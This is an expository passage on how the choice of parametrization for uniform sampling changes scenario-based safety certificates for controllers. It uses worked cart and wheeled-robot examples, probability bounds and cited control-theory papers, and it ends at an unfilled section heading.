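# Uniform sampling over simulator parameters: how the choice of parametrization changes a safety certificate

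## What does a scenario certificate promise, and where does the sampling distribution enter?

A scenario certificate is a statistical guarantee about a controller, the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers obtain it in a simulator. They know the physics of the machine except for a few numbers, such as its mass or the friction under its wheels, so they draw those numbers at random, run the controller once per draw, and count the failures. A low count lets them bound the probability that the controller fails on a new draw. The method comes from control theory and optimization under uncertainty, and engineers now apply it to neural network controllers as well as hand-designed ones.

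Each such guarantee depends on the distribution from which the unknown parameters are drawn, which the mathematics does not specify. Engineers who know only a parameter's range usually sample uniformly from it. But a draw that is uniform in mass is not uniform in the logarithm of mass or in 1/mass, although all three describe the same machine. The same controller, tested over the same range with the same number of runs, can therefore receive different certificates depending on which quantity is sampled uniformly. Philosophers met this problem long before engineers did, in disputes over the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them.

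### A robot with two unknown numbers

Suppose, for example, that a small wheeled robot has to stop short of obstacles. Its mass, including its load, is between 1 and 10 kg, and the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor is between 0.2 and 0.8. Mass and friction are the simulator parameters, the physical quantities that the engineer sets before a run without knowing their real values exactly.

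The controller stays fixed. Suppose it fails only when the mass is below 1.1 kg and the friction is below 0.25, because a light robot on a slippery floor locks its wheels and skids. This corner of the range is the failure set, the set of parameter values for which the controller breaks its safety requirement. It depends on the controller and the simulated physics, not on how the parameters are sampled.

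The engineer draws mass and friction from a sampling distribution P. The violation probability V is the probability of the failure set under P. If P is uniform over the whole rectangle of masses and frictions, V is the corner's share of the area, (0.1/9) × (0.05/0.6) = 1/1080, or about 0.09%. The engineer cannot calculate V this way because she does not know where the corner is and sees only whether each run fails.

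Many controllers have already been trained on random parameters through domain randomization, in which engineers randomly vary masses, shapes and other simulator settings so that the controller copes with a real machine that differs from the model. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) point out in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that such training usually draws new parameters in every episode, whereas the scenario approach fixes its draws at the outset.

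### From clean runs to a bound

The simplest certificate needs one line of algebra. Suppose that V is in fact larger than some tolerated level ε. A single draw then misses the failure set with probability 1 − V, which is less than 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. Choose N large enough that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

for some small β. A controller with V above ε now gets through all N runs without a failure with probability at most β. So if the N runs do come out clean, the engineer may state that V ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − β.

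Solving for N gives ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), rounded up. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (Bai, Tempo and Fu) uses this sample size, which two earlier papers had derived independently. For ε = 2% and β = one in a million, it is 684 runs. The formula does not depend on the number of unknown parameters, so a simulator with two hundred of them also needs 684 runs.

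ε and β are easy to confuse. ε concerns the controller: how much of P's probability may fall on failures. β concerns the test: how often an unlucky batch of draws would pass a controller that deserved to fail. It is a long-run error rate of the procedure, and 1 − β is not the probability that this particular controller is safe. β is also the cheaper of the two to shrink. Going from one in a million to one in ten billion raises N from 684 to 1,140, while merely halving ε to 1% raises it to 1,375.

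A fixed control law can still be certified if a few runs fail. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) counts the failures on fresh draws and sets the bound at the violation probability for which that many failures or fewer would occur with probability β. With no failures, the equation reduces to the one above. With one failure in 684 runs, the bound rises from 2% to about 2.4%, and the engineer would need 827 runs to keep it at 2%.

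They also attach two conditions that are easy to break. The controller must not depend on the draws that test it, and an engineer who tests several candidates must divide β among the attempts. If ten attempts share an overall β of one in a million equally, each has a β of one in ten million and needs 798 fresh runs. An engineer who keeps adjusting the controller until it passes all of the same 684 draws has no certificate by this argument.

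### When the draws also shape the controller

Often, though, the engineer wants to use the draws for design, choosing controller settings that minimize the design objective while meeting the requirement on every drawn pair of mass and friction. The optimization then enforces the clean record, and the scenario theorem shows what can still be concluded from it.

Let the design have d decision variables, the numbers that the optimizer may adjust, and let the problem be convex: for each drawn parameter value, any blend of two acceptable designs is itself acceptable, and the cost is linear. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the optimized design has V ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − β once

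Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i draws out of N. The left-hand side is a binomial tail, the probability of seeing fewer than d failures in N runs when each run fails with probability ε. Adjusting d variables therefore costs exactly as much as d − 1 failures cost a fixed controller. With one variable the formula collapses to (1 − ε)^N and N is 684 again; with two it is 827.

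The proof uses convexity to limit the number of support constraints, Campi and Garatti's term for the draws whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them, so at most d draws determine the design and the others serve as a held-out test. A cruder version of the argument considers every set of d draws, each of which determines a candidate design. If a candidate's violation probability exceeds ε, it satisfies the constraints from all the remaining N − d draws with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) ways to choose the d draws, so the solution's violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d). Campi and Garatti replaced this earlier bound with the binomial tail.

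For ten variables, ε = 1% and β = 1 in 100,000, the older bound requires 8,675 draws and the binomial tail requires 2,942. The first result in this line, from *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005), would have required a hundred million. The binomial tail cannot be improved in general, because it is the exact probability for one class of convex problems.

All these formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the draws are independent. If the draws came in clusters of near-copies, 684 of them might carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones, and the powers of 1 − ε would not be justified. A different problem arises without convexity, because the solution may then depend on every draw, as a neural network does when it memorizes its training cases, leaving none to test it.

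Learned controllers are seldom convex in their settings, but there are ways around this. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, train on one part of their sampled environments and certify on the other, so the certification doesn't depend on how the policy was produced. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) allows any method for preparing a neural controller and a function that certifies its safety, and only the last step is a linear program, which is convex. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, keep the controller fixed and optimize a single number, so d = 1 however complicated the robot is. They score each run by its safety margin and take the lowest score as a threshold. If the worst of 684 runs stopped 30 cm short of the obstacle, then, with the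 same confidence as before, a run with a new draw from P stops at least 30 cm short with probability at least 98%.

### What "distribution-free" means

These calculations do not use the shape of P. The zero-failure argument needs only V and treats each run as the toss of a coin with that bias. The literature therefore calls the theorem distribution-free. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that this means the guarantee does not depend on the underlying probability measure. The person who applies the theorem does not need to know P.

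A scenario certificate doesn't require a formula for P, which is a strength when the samples come from the real world. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe et al., 2022) considers a drone whose mission depends on the weather, with a record of past weather to sample from. P is then the actual distribution of weather where the drone flies, and the certificate applies to the drone's future flights as long as future weather resembles the record.

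In a simulator with unknown mass and friction, the engineer chooses P herself. Calafiore and Campi note that P both generates the draws and is the measure used to judge the result. The theorem holds for every P, but each certificate applies only to the P that produced its draws. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme distributions for the same controller and physics. One that avoids the failure set gives V = 0, and one that lies entirely inside it gives V = 1. They conclude that the probability is "meaningless" without some reasoning behind the choice of distribution.

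The wheeled robot example does not depend on such extremes. Under the uniform distribution, the robot's violation probability is 1/1080, and a sample of 684 runs contains no violations slightly more than half the time. In a warehouse where a fifth of the loads leave the robot under 1.1 kg and, independently, half of the floor is wet enough to bring friction below 0.25, the robot skids on one trip in ten. The certificate is still true, because it states only that V ≤ 2% under the uniform distribution.

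More runs would not have helped. A million uniform draws would produce about 926 failures and give an accurate estimate of V, near 0.09%, but V under uniform sampling has little to do with the failure rate in the warehouse. Increasing N makes the estimate of V under P more precise without showing whether P was the right distribution. A very small β can make this easy to forget because it is the most impressive figure on the certificate, though it concerns only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from P.

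In *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) sample a machine's states uniformly and state explicitly that their P is a reference measure chosen by the user, not the true distribution of states. Lefringhausen and colleagues draw from a posterior, which is already updated with measurements of the real system, but they assume that the real parameters came from the prior. Samari and colleagues describe ε as the fraction of the space on which violations are tolerable. That is a fair reading if the fraction is measured by P. It equals a share of the volume only if P is uniform, and volume itself depends on the coordinates. It is a further question how such a fraction relates to the one robot on the warehouse floor, whose mass has a single value.

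### The range and the weights

The range fixes which parameter values are possible, which is enough to ask whether the controller ever fails, while the distribution fixes how much each value counts. Badings and colleagues give a reason for using a distribution as well. A drone that flies safely in most weather may have no safe plan for a rare storm, and a test that requires success for all parameter values would then reject it. The drawback is that a scenario certificate never excludes failure. In an artificial example of Calafiore and Campi's, one millionth of the range carries a severe requirement. The lowest achievable objective value is one million if the design must meet that requirement everywhere, and zero if it may ignore a part of the range that small.

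Uniform sampling makes the two roles hard to separate, because changing the range also changes the weights. Suppose the engineer widens the robot's mass range from 1–10 kg to 1–100 kg as a precaution, and the controller handles all the heavier masses. The failure set is unchanged, but its probability falls by a factor of eleven, so the controller looks safer even though widening the range did not make it safer.

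A worked example from the control literature shows how far the weights can drift from what a range suggests. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, design a compensator, a device that cancels a measured disturbance, for a system with four uncertain coefficients. They express all four through two auxiliary numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and draw 5,206 pairs uniformly between −1/3 and 1/3. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰ they certify that the variance of the output stays at or below 1.16. One coefficient, a, measures how much of the output carries over from one time step to the next, and their formula for it is

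a = 0.45 + 0.5 (1 − exp(−8000 (θ₁² + θ₂²))).

So a ranges from 0.45 to almost 0.95, but the exponential decays so fast that systems with a between 0.45 and 0.94 together have only about 0.35% of the probability. That is less than ε, so the certificate would have stayed true even if the compensator had failed on every one of them. This does no harm here, because the variance is lower in that range. If a had been sampled uniformly, 98% of the runs would have had a in that range.

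## How does a change of coordinates change the failure probability, and by how much?

A change of coordinates changes the violation probability V because it changes how often uniform sampling draws each cart. The failure set stays the same. A controller that fails on a cart of 0.105 kg fails on it whether the simulator uses its mass, the logarithm of its mass or 1/mass as the parameter, but an engineer who samples uniformly will draw carts near that mass far more often in some coordinates than in others.

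### The change-of-variables formula

Let θ be a simulator parameter between a and b. Let φ = g(θ) be another way of writing it, where g is smooth and either always rises or always falls. Suppose the engineer draws φ uniformly and converts each draw back into θ. A short interval of θ with width dθ corresponds to an interval of φ with width |g′(θ)| dθ, because the derivative g′ measures how fast φ moves when θ moves. The probability of the interval is its share of the total width in φ, so the density in θ is

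p(θ) = |g′(θ)| / |g(b) − g(a)|.

Draws are denser where g is steep and sparser where it is flat. D'Agostini's primer *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* describes the transformation as one that "squeezes or stretches" the scale. Only a linear g has a constant derivative, so switching from kilograms to grams, or from a mass to its deviation from a nominal value, doesn't change the distribution. For a failure set that runs from c to d, integrating the density gives a failure probability of |g(d) − g(c)| / |g(b) − g(a)|.

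*Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (Cufaro Petroni, 2018) gives an example with round numbers. If X is uniform between 0 and 100, it exceeds 50 with probability 1/2. X exceeds 50 exactly when X² exceeds 2,500, which has probability 3/4 if X² is instead uniform between 0 and 10,000. The probabilities differ because X and X² cannot both be uniform. A uniform X² gives X the density x/5,000, so larger values of X are more likely.

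Cufaro Petroni adds that the discrepancy disappears for a finite list. If X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, squaring only relabels the numbers, and 50 of the 100 still lie above the threshold. Similarly, an engineer who runs the controller once on each of ten listed masses counts the same number of failures in every coordinate. But she still has to decide how to space the masses, and equal steps in kilograms give a different list from equal ratios.

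With several parameters, the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives of g, replaces g′. It measures how much the map stretches a small volume. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to build complicated distributions out of simple ones. The determinant matters for simulators because a new coordinate may combine old ones. Suppose one engineer draws uniformly over pairs of the wheeled robot's unknown mass and friction coefficient μ. Another describes the same situations by mass and friction force, μmg, and draws uniformly over those pairs. The Jacobian determinant is mg, so the second engineer's density over mass and μ is proportional to mass. This gives less weight to the light, slippery corner where the robot skids, and the violation probability falls from 0.093% to 0.018%.

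### One controller, three answers

A controller has to bring a small cart to rest. Every T = 0.01 s it measures the speed v and applies an opposing force Kv, with K = 22 N·s/m, which it holds until the next measurement. A force Kv that acts for T seconds changes the speed of a mass m by KTv/m, so

v(k+1) = (1 − KT/m) v(k).

Here KT is 0.22 kg. The speed decays to zero only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires m above 0.11 kg. A cart of 0.22 kg stops in a single step. For a cart of 0.1 kg the factor is −1.2, so each correction reverses the cart's direction and increases its speed by 20%. After a quarter of a second it is moving at about 95 times its initial speed.

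The engineer knows only that m lies between 0.1 and 10 kg. The failure set is the bottom ten grams of that range, from 0.1 to 0.11 kg. The formula gives its probability in each coordinate:

- uniform in m: (0.11 − 0.1) / 9.9 = 0.10%
- uniform in ln m: ln(1.1) / ln(100) = 2.07%
- uniform in 1/m: (10 − 9.09) / 9.9 = 9.2%

Suppose the engineer wants the same 2% certificate as before, which takes 684 clean runs.

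| Quantity drawn uniformly | Density at mass m | Half the draws lie below | Expected failures in 684 runs | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1/9.9 | 5.05 kg | 0.7 | 50% |
| ln m | 1/(4.61 m) | 1 kg | 14 | 6 in 10 million |
| 1/m | 1/(9.9 m²) | 0.20 kg | 63 | below 10⁻²⁸ |

The test works correctly in every row. When mass is sampled uniformly, the test issues the certificate about half the time, and the certificate is then true. When mass is sampled log-uniformly, V is slightly above 2%, so the certificate would be false, and the test issues it less than once in a million attempts, within the limit set by β. The engineers in the first two rows agree about the controller, the physics, the range and the number of runs, so their chances of getting the certificate differ only because they sample mass differently.

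Both alternatives to mass are plausible choices. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) uses the same three coordinates, θ, log θ and 1/θ, to show that a uniform density does not stay uniform under reparametrization. In the cart's equation, mass appears only in the factor 1 − KT/m. An engineer who wrote the equation as v(k+1) = a·v(k), with an unknown coefficient a between −1.2 and 0.978, would naturally draw a uniformly, which is the same as drawing 1/m uniformly. If the mass were that of a solid ball of known material, another engineer might uniformly draw the diameter, which is proportional to the cube root of the mass, and get a V of 0.89%.

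The friction coefficient μ gives a similar spread. A vehicle traveling at 10 m/s has 40 m to stop, and μ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on generating driving videos with matching road physics, cites measurements of 0.8 to 1.0 for dry roads and 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow, so the range runs from a dry road to a surface with at most half the friction of new snow. With the brakes fully applied, the vehicle needs v²/(2μg) meters to stop, so it fails when μ is below 0.127.

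The failure probability V is 3.4% if μ is uniform, 11% if log μ is uniform, and 24% if the stopping distance is uniform between its extremes of 5.7 and 51 m. Stopping distance is a tempting choice because the safety requirement refers to it. Surfaces with μ below 0.25 make up 19% of the draws when μ is uniform, 42% when log μ is uniform, and 67.5% when stopping distance is uniform.

### Any failure probability is possible

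If the failure set F and the rest of the range both have positive length, then for every t strictly between 0 and 1 there is a smooth increasing coordinate in which uniform sampling gives a failure probability of V = t.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that every smooth positive density p on the range is uniform in some coordinate. Let g(θ) be the cumulative distribution function of p, the probability that p gives to values up to θ. Its derivative is p, which is positive, so g rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is a valid coordinate. By the change-of-variables formula, drawing g(θ) uniformly gives θ the density g′(θ) = p(θ).

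The second step is to find a smooth, positive density that gives F probability t. A density concentrated on F can give it more than t, and one concentrated outside F can give it less. Both can be made smooth and positive, since rounding off the jumps at the edges of F moves arbitrarily little probability. Mixing them with weights w and 1 − w gives another smooth, positive density. As w goes from 0 to 1, the probability of F under the mixture moves continuously from below t to above t, so it equals t for some w. By the first step, that mixture is uniform in its own cumulative distribution function.

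Papamakarios and colleagues give a construction that extends the first step to any number of parameters. The first new coordinate is the cumulative distribution function of the first parameter, the second is that of the second parameter given the first, and so on. Each new coordinate depends only on its own parameter and the earlier ones, so the Jacobian matrix is triangular and its determinant is the product of the conditional densities. This product is the joint density p, so the new coordinates are uniform on a cube.

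For the cart, ordinary powers of the mass are enough. If m^s is uniform, the violation probability is

V = (1.1^s − 1) / (100^s − 1).

The failure probability is about one in three million when s = 3, 50% when s = −7.3, and 99% when s = −48.3.

The theorem shows that requiring sampling to be uniform in some smooth coordinate puts no limit on V. A certificate is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the coordinate, and that choice has to be justified on grounds other than the mathematics of sampling. The theorem doesn't make all coordinates equally reasonable. Nobody would sample the 48th power of 1/m, and one can pick the power that yields a desired answer only after learning where the controller fails.

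### How far can ordinary coordinates disagree?

If the engineer can narrow the choice to a few coordinates, the possible disagreement between them is finite and easy to calculate. Let p̂ be the density she samples from and p the density that someone else prefers. Let M be the largest value that the density ratio p/p̂ takes anywhere in the range. Then p is at most M times p̂ at every point, and adding up both sides over the failure set gives

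V under p ≤ M × (V under p̂).

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) apply this inequality to the scenario approach in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*. To guarantee a failure probability of at most ε under p while sampling from p̂, the engineer requires a failure probability of at most ε/M under p̂.

For a parameter with limits a and b, let r = b/a. The ratio of the log-uniform density to the uniform density at θ is (b − a)/(θ ln r). It is largest at the bottom of the range, where it equals (r − 1)/ln r. The inverse ratio is largest at the top, where it equals r ln r/(r − 1), which is always smaller than (r − 1)/ln r. For densities uniform in θ and uniform in 1/θ, the largest ratio is r in both directions.

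| r | V in log θ, at most this many times V in θ | V in θ, at most this many times V in log θ | Between θ and 1/θ, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 3 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 100 |

The cart's mass range has r = 100, and switching from uniform sampling in mass to uniform sampling in log-mass raises its V by a factor of 20.5, against a bound of 21.5. The bound is nearly tight because the failure set is small and lies exactly where the density ratio peaks.

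The bound is too pessimistic for larger failure sets, since a set that takes up 2% of the range can't lie entirely at the peak of the log-uniform density. With one parameter, the exact worst case is a failure set that fills the bottom of the range. If this set has probability V under the uniform distribution, it has probability ln(1 + (r − 1)V)/ln r under the log-uniform distribution. For r = 3, a V of 2% can become at most 3.6%. For r = 100, it can become at most 24%, compared with 43% under the simple bound.

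Guaranteeing the log-uniform result from draws that are uniform in mass requires dividing the 2% threshold by 21.5, which gives 0.093%. Meeting that threshold takes about 14,800 runs without a failure, instead of 684. The cart would almost certainly fail that test, as it should, since its V under the log-uniform distribution is above 2%.

Most other measures of the distance between two distributions are of little use for small probabilities. Heinlein and colleagues took 25 bell-shaped distributions and asked how low the violation probability under one reference distribution must be to guarantee 1% under all 25, using the best reference distribution for each measure. The threshold was 0.49% with the density ratio and 0.03% with the χ² distance, a common alternative. Three other measures allowed no violations at all. One of these, total variation, bounds the difference between two probabilities,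 so a total variation of 0.24 lets any probability, however small, rise by as much as 24 percentage points.

The density ratio can be infinite. If a friction range starts at exactly zero, r is infinite and no log-uniform distribution exists. In Cufaro Petroni's example, moving from a uniform X to a uniform X² can at most double a probability, but moving from a uniform X² to a uniform X can increase it by an unlimited factor. Values of X below 1 have a probability of 0.01% when X² is uniform and 1% when X is, and this 100-fold difference grows as the cutoff is lowered toward zero.

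### More parameters, larger factors

When an engineer draws parameters independently, the joint density is the product of the separate densities, so the factors multiply. Ten parameters that each vary by a factor of two contribute about 1.44 each, which gives a product of about 39. For the reciprocals of the ten parameters, each contributes 2, and the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

*One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) trains a robot hand to handle jointed objects, and its sampling ranges show how such a product builds up. It multiplies the mass of an object's top part by a number drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 and the mass of its bottom part by one between 5 and 100. It draws the object's friction coefficient between 1 and 2, the hand's between 1 and 1.5, and the friction loss in the joint between 50 and 60. If all five draws are independent, switching to log-uniform sampling could multiply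 a violation probability by up to 22.5. The twentyfold range of the bottom mass contributes a factor of 6.3, and the narrow range for the joint contributes a factor of only 1.1.

Heinlein and colleagues tested the bound in two dimensions. Their controller plans a short sequence of commands against 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square. They then ran the plan on disturbances drawn only from the four corners of the square, where both components lie in the outer half of their intervals. Restricting each component this way doubles the density, so M = 4 for the two together. Over 800 repetitions, the bound slightly overestimated the violation probability and closely predicted how it varied between repetitions.

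The factor of 39 applies only to a tiny failure set in the corner where all ten parameters are near their lower limits. A failure set that fills 2% of the ten-dimensional range has a probability of at most about 8% under the log-uniform distribution, whereas multiplying 2% by 39 would give 78%. If failure depends on only one of the ten parameters, the other nine don't contribute, and the factor is 1.44.

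Even with only two parameters, the choice of coordinates can change the verdict. When mass and friction are both uniform, the wheeled robot's failure probability V is 0.093%, and it has a slightly better than even chance of completing 684 runs without a failure. When both logarithms are uniform, V rises to 0.67% and that chance drops to 1%. When both reciprocals are uniform, V is 2.7%, above the 2% limit, and the chance is less than one in a hundred million.

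### Where the failures lie

The density ratio bounds how much the failure probability can change, but the actual change depends on where the failure set lies. On the cart's mass range of 0.1 to 10 kg, the uniform and log-uniform densities are equal at 2.15 kg, so a narrow band of failures around that mass would have nearly the same probability under both. The log-uniform distribution gives more weight to failures below 2.15 kg and less to failures above it.

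No coordinate is cautious for every kind of failure. Suppose the cart must also lose nine tenths of its speed within one second. The same controller is too weak to do that for carts above 9.66 kg. These carts have a probability of 3.4% if mass is uniform, 0.74% if log-mass is, and 0.035% if 1/mass is. An engineer who switched to 1/mass because it had revealed the instability of light carts would then rarely sample the heavy carts that slow down too gradually.

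A change of coordinates has little effect on the failure probability when failures are spread evenly across the range. If the controller failed for a tenth of a gram out of every five grams across the whole range, V would be within a tenth of a percentage point of 2% in all three coordinates. A smooth density hardly changes over five grams, so failures account for about 2% of the probability in each five-gram stretch, however much probability that stretch has.

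Failures seem likely at the edges of the range, because designers usually tune a controller near the middle and physical effects such as overshoot grow steadily in one direction. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bases its sampling method on the expectation that failures concentrate where the nominal distribution puts little probability. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) provides some evidence of a one-sided effect. In it, a robot pushes an object while its planner runs eight simulations with different physics in parallel. The simulations with low mass or low friction overshot and built up large position errors, while those with high mass moved less.

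However, these were prediction errors, not violations of a safety requirement. In the same experiments, contact timing affected the outcome more than smooth changes in mass or friction did. When a slight difference in timing decides whether a push succeeds, failures may be scattered across the parameter range, and the choice of coordinate would then matter less.

When parameter ranges are narrow, changing coordinates has little effect on the failure probability, wherever the failures lie. *GzDRL* (2026), a toolkit for training controllers in the Gazebo simulator, includes a test in which a quadrotor balances a pendulum. The test scales the mass, the inertia and two motor time constants by independent factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Each range has r = 1.22, so switching from uniform to log-uniform sampling can multiply the violation probability by at most 1.11 per parameter, or 1.5 for all four.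 A probability of 2% could therefore rise to at most 3%. The choice between these coordinates matters little for a parameter known to within 10%, but it can matter more than anything else on the certificate for one known only to within a factor of a hundred.

### Controllers designed on the draws

So far the controller has been fixed, but when it is trained on the sampled parameters, a change of coordinates also changes the controller. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual training objective, which is to find the controller with the highest average return over the sampling distribution. Parameter values that are rarely sampled have little influence on that average.

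The cart shows how strong the effect can be. Let the designer choose K to minimize the average, over all masses, of the squared speed that remains after one step. For a cart that starts at unit speed this is the average of (1 − KT/m)², which is quadratic in K and has its minimum at

KT = (average of 1/m) / (average of 1/m²).

The best K is 46.5 when mass is sampled uniformly, 19.8 when log-mass is, and 15.0 when 1/mass is. The controllers with K = 19.8 and K = 15.0 are stable over the whole mass range. The controller with K = 46.5 is unstable for every cart below 0.23 kg. It still has the best average under uniform mass because only one draw in 75 is that light, and faster braking of heavy carts improves the average more than the light carts worsen it. Its violation probability is 1.3% when mass is uniform and 18% when log-mass is uniform.

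This contrast comes largely from the short-horizon objective. If the designer minimized the average squared speed after many steps, the masses whose speeds shrink least, or even grow, would dominate the average. As the number of steps increases, the best K approaches 19.8 in all three coordinates. When an objective penalizes the worst cases heavily enough, the best K depends only on the range of masses and not on how each coordinate weights them.

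In a scenario design, where the controller must succeed on every draw, the effect is smaller and harder to notice. A higher K stops heavy carts sooner, so suppose the designer draws 684 masses and raises K as far as possible while keeping the cart stable for all of them. The cart is stable for every drawn mass only if K is below 200 times the smallest one. The smallest mass is typically 0.110 kg under uniform sampling, which gives K = 22, the controller in the earlier example. It is typically 0.1005 kg under log-uniform sampling, which gives K = 20.1.

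Both designs have one decision variable and 684 draws, so both receive the same certificate, V ≤ 2%. The typical value of V, measured under each design's own distribution, is also 0.10% for both. These figures don't reveal that one controller fails for carts lighter than 0.110 kg and the other only for those lighter than 0.1005 kg.

The training distribution also matters in experiments with learned controllers, though these have not isolated the choice of coordinates. In the quadrotor test in *GzDRL*, a controller trained on fixed parameters earned an average reward of 440 over 1,000 randomized episodes, while one trained on randomized parameters earned 643. Rewards varied widely between episodes for both controllers. So randomization can change a controller considerably even over a range too narrow for reparametrization to matter much.

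*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares controllers trained with the same network and learning algorithm on a single central parameter value, on uniform draws over the full range, and on distributions that several methods adjusted during training. The comparison uses coverage, the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn environments in which a controller's reward passed a threshold. The paper's own adjustable distribution matched or beat the others in every task, and did particularly well where the solvable region was off-center or irregular in shape. But coverage also depends on the parametrization, because the test environments are drawn uniformly over quantities such as link masses and joint frictions. Drawing them uniformly in log-mass instead would change the scores, and perhaps the ranking.

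*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the sampling distribution affects a certified result. Its method uses sampled disturbances to find a region of starting states from which a system stays safe forever with at least a stated probability. Wu, Ong and Xue ran it on one system with four disturbance distributions, one uniform and three bell-shaped, all over the same set of possible values. Distributions more concentrated around zero generally produced larger certified regions at the same level of safety.

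The experiment varied the density and kept the coordinate fixed. But each bell-shaped density is uniform in the coordinate given by its own cumulative distribution function, so the experiment also compares four parametrizations of one disturbance. Two other calculations in the experiment used only the set of possible disturbances, and each gave the same region for all four distributions.

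## Does knowing only a range amount to knowing a uniform distribution?

Knowing that a cart's mass lies between 0.1 and 10 kg rules out every mass outside that range but leaves open how likely each mass inside it is. A uniform distribution also assigns a probability to every part of the range, such as 50% to masses above 5.05 kg and 0.1% to masses below 0.11 kg. An engineer who knows only the range doesn't know these probabilities.

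*Constraints versus Priors* (Stark, 2015) makes this argument about Bayesian statistics, where an analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before any data arrive. Stark calls a known set of possible values a constraint. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of the energy an X-ray specimen absorbs, which must be between 0 and 100% of the energy that hits it. Physics sets these limits but does not determine how probable the values between them are.

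The lecture notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, adapted partly from Stark's paper, give a simple example. An analyst knows that a number θ lies between −1 and 1 and assigns it a uniform prior. That prior implies a 50% chance that θ is positive, a 50% chance that its absolute value exceeds 1/2, and a 90% chance that its absolute value exceeds 1/10. Knowing the range implies none of these probabilities, only that the total probability between −1 and 1 is one.

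Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, goes further, writing that any particular prior adds "an infinite amount of information" to a constraint such as a range, because the analyst has picked one function from an infinite-dimensional set. This argument applies to a log-uniform prior as much as to a uniform one, so it is a reason not to derive any distribution from a range alone, and it gives no reason to switch coordinates.

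### How much does a uniform prior add?

Stark also proposes a way to measure the added information. His example, estimating a bounded normal mean, can be described as weighing a robot. Suppose the robot's mass differs from its nominal value by θ kg, with θ between −τ and τ, and a scale measures θ with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 kg. The analyst chooses a rule for estimating θ from the reading, and the rule's risk at a given θ is its average squared error over repeated weighings.

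If she uses only the constraint, she can choose the rule that minimizes the largest risk anywhere in the range. The largest risk of that rule is the minimax risk. If she has a prior, she can instead minimize the risk averaged over the prior, and the smallest achievable average is the Bayes risk. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the Bayes risk is never above the minimax risk. When it is lower, the prior has added information that the constraint did not contain. Under some technical conditions, the two risks are equal for the least favorable prior, which is the one with the highest Bayes risk. This prior is usually not uniform.

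The difference is large even before anyone uses the scale. With no reading, the best guess is θ = 0, and its squared error can be as high as τ². Under a uniform prior, the average squared error is τ²/3, a third of the worst case. With one reading and τ = 1, the minimax risk is 0.45 and the Bayes risk under the uniform prior is just under 0.25. The least favorable prior here puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1.

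An analyst can still make good use of a constraint without a prior. In *Minimax expected measure confidence sets for restricted location parameters*, Evans, Hansen and Stark (2005) look for short 95% confidence intervals, which must contain the true θ in at least 95% of repeated weighings, whatever θ is. The usual interval, the reading plus or minus 1.96 kg, is 3.9 kg long. If θ is known to lie within 2 kg of zero, removing the impossible values from this interval reduces its average length to at most 3.2 kg, and their best procedure reduces it to 2.8 kg.

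That procedure takes the reading plus or minus 1.645 kg, extends the interval to include zero if necessary, and cuts it off at the limits of the range. When θ is positive, the interval can exclude it only if the interval's upper end is below θ. The analyst therefore has to guard against error on only one side, so 1.645 is enough.

A Bayesian 95% credible interval instead contains 95% of the posterior probability, which combines the prior with the reading. A common version leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it never contains the limit τ. If a robot's deviation is exactly τ, this interval misses it at every weighing. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 95%, because a uniform prior gives that exact value zero probability. An interval made up of the most probable values avoids missing every time, but for some values of θ it can also contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

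### Twenty parameters at once

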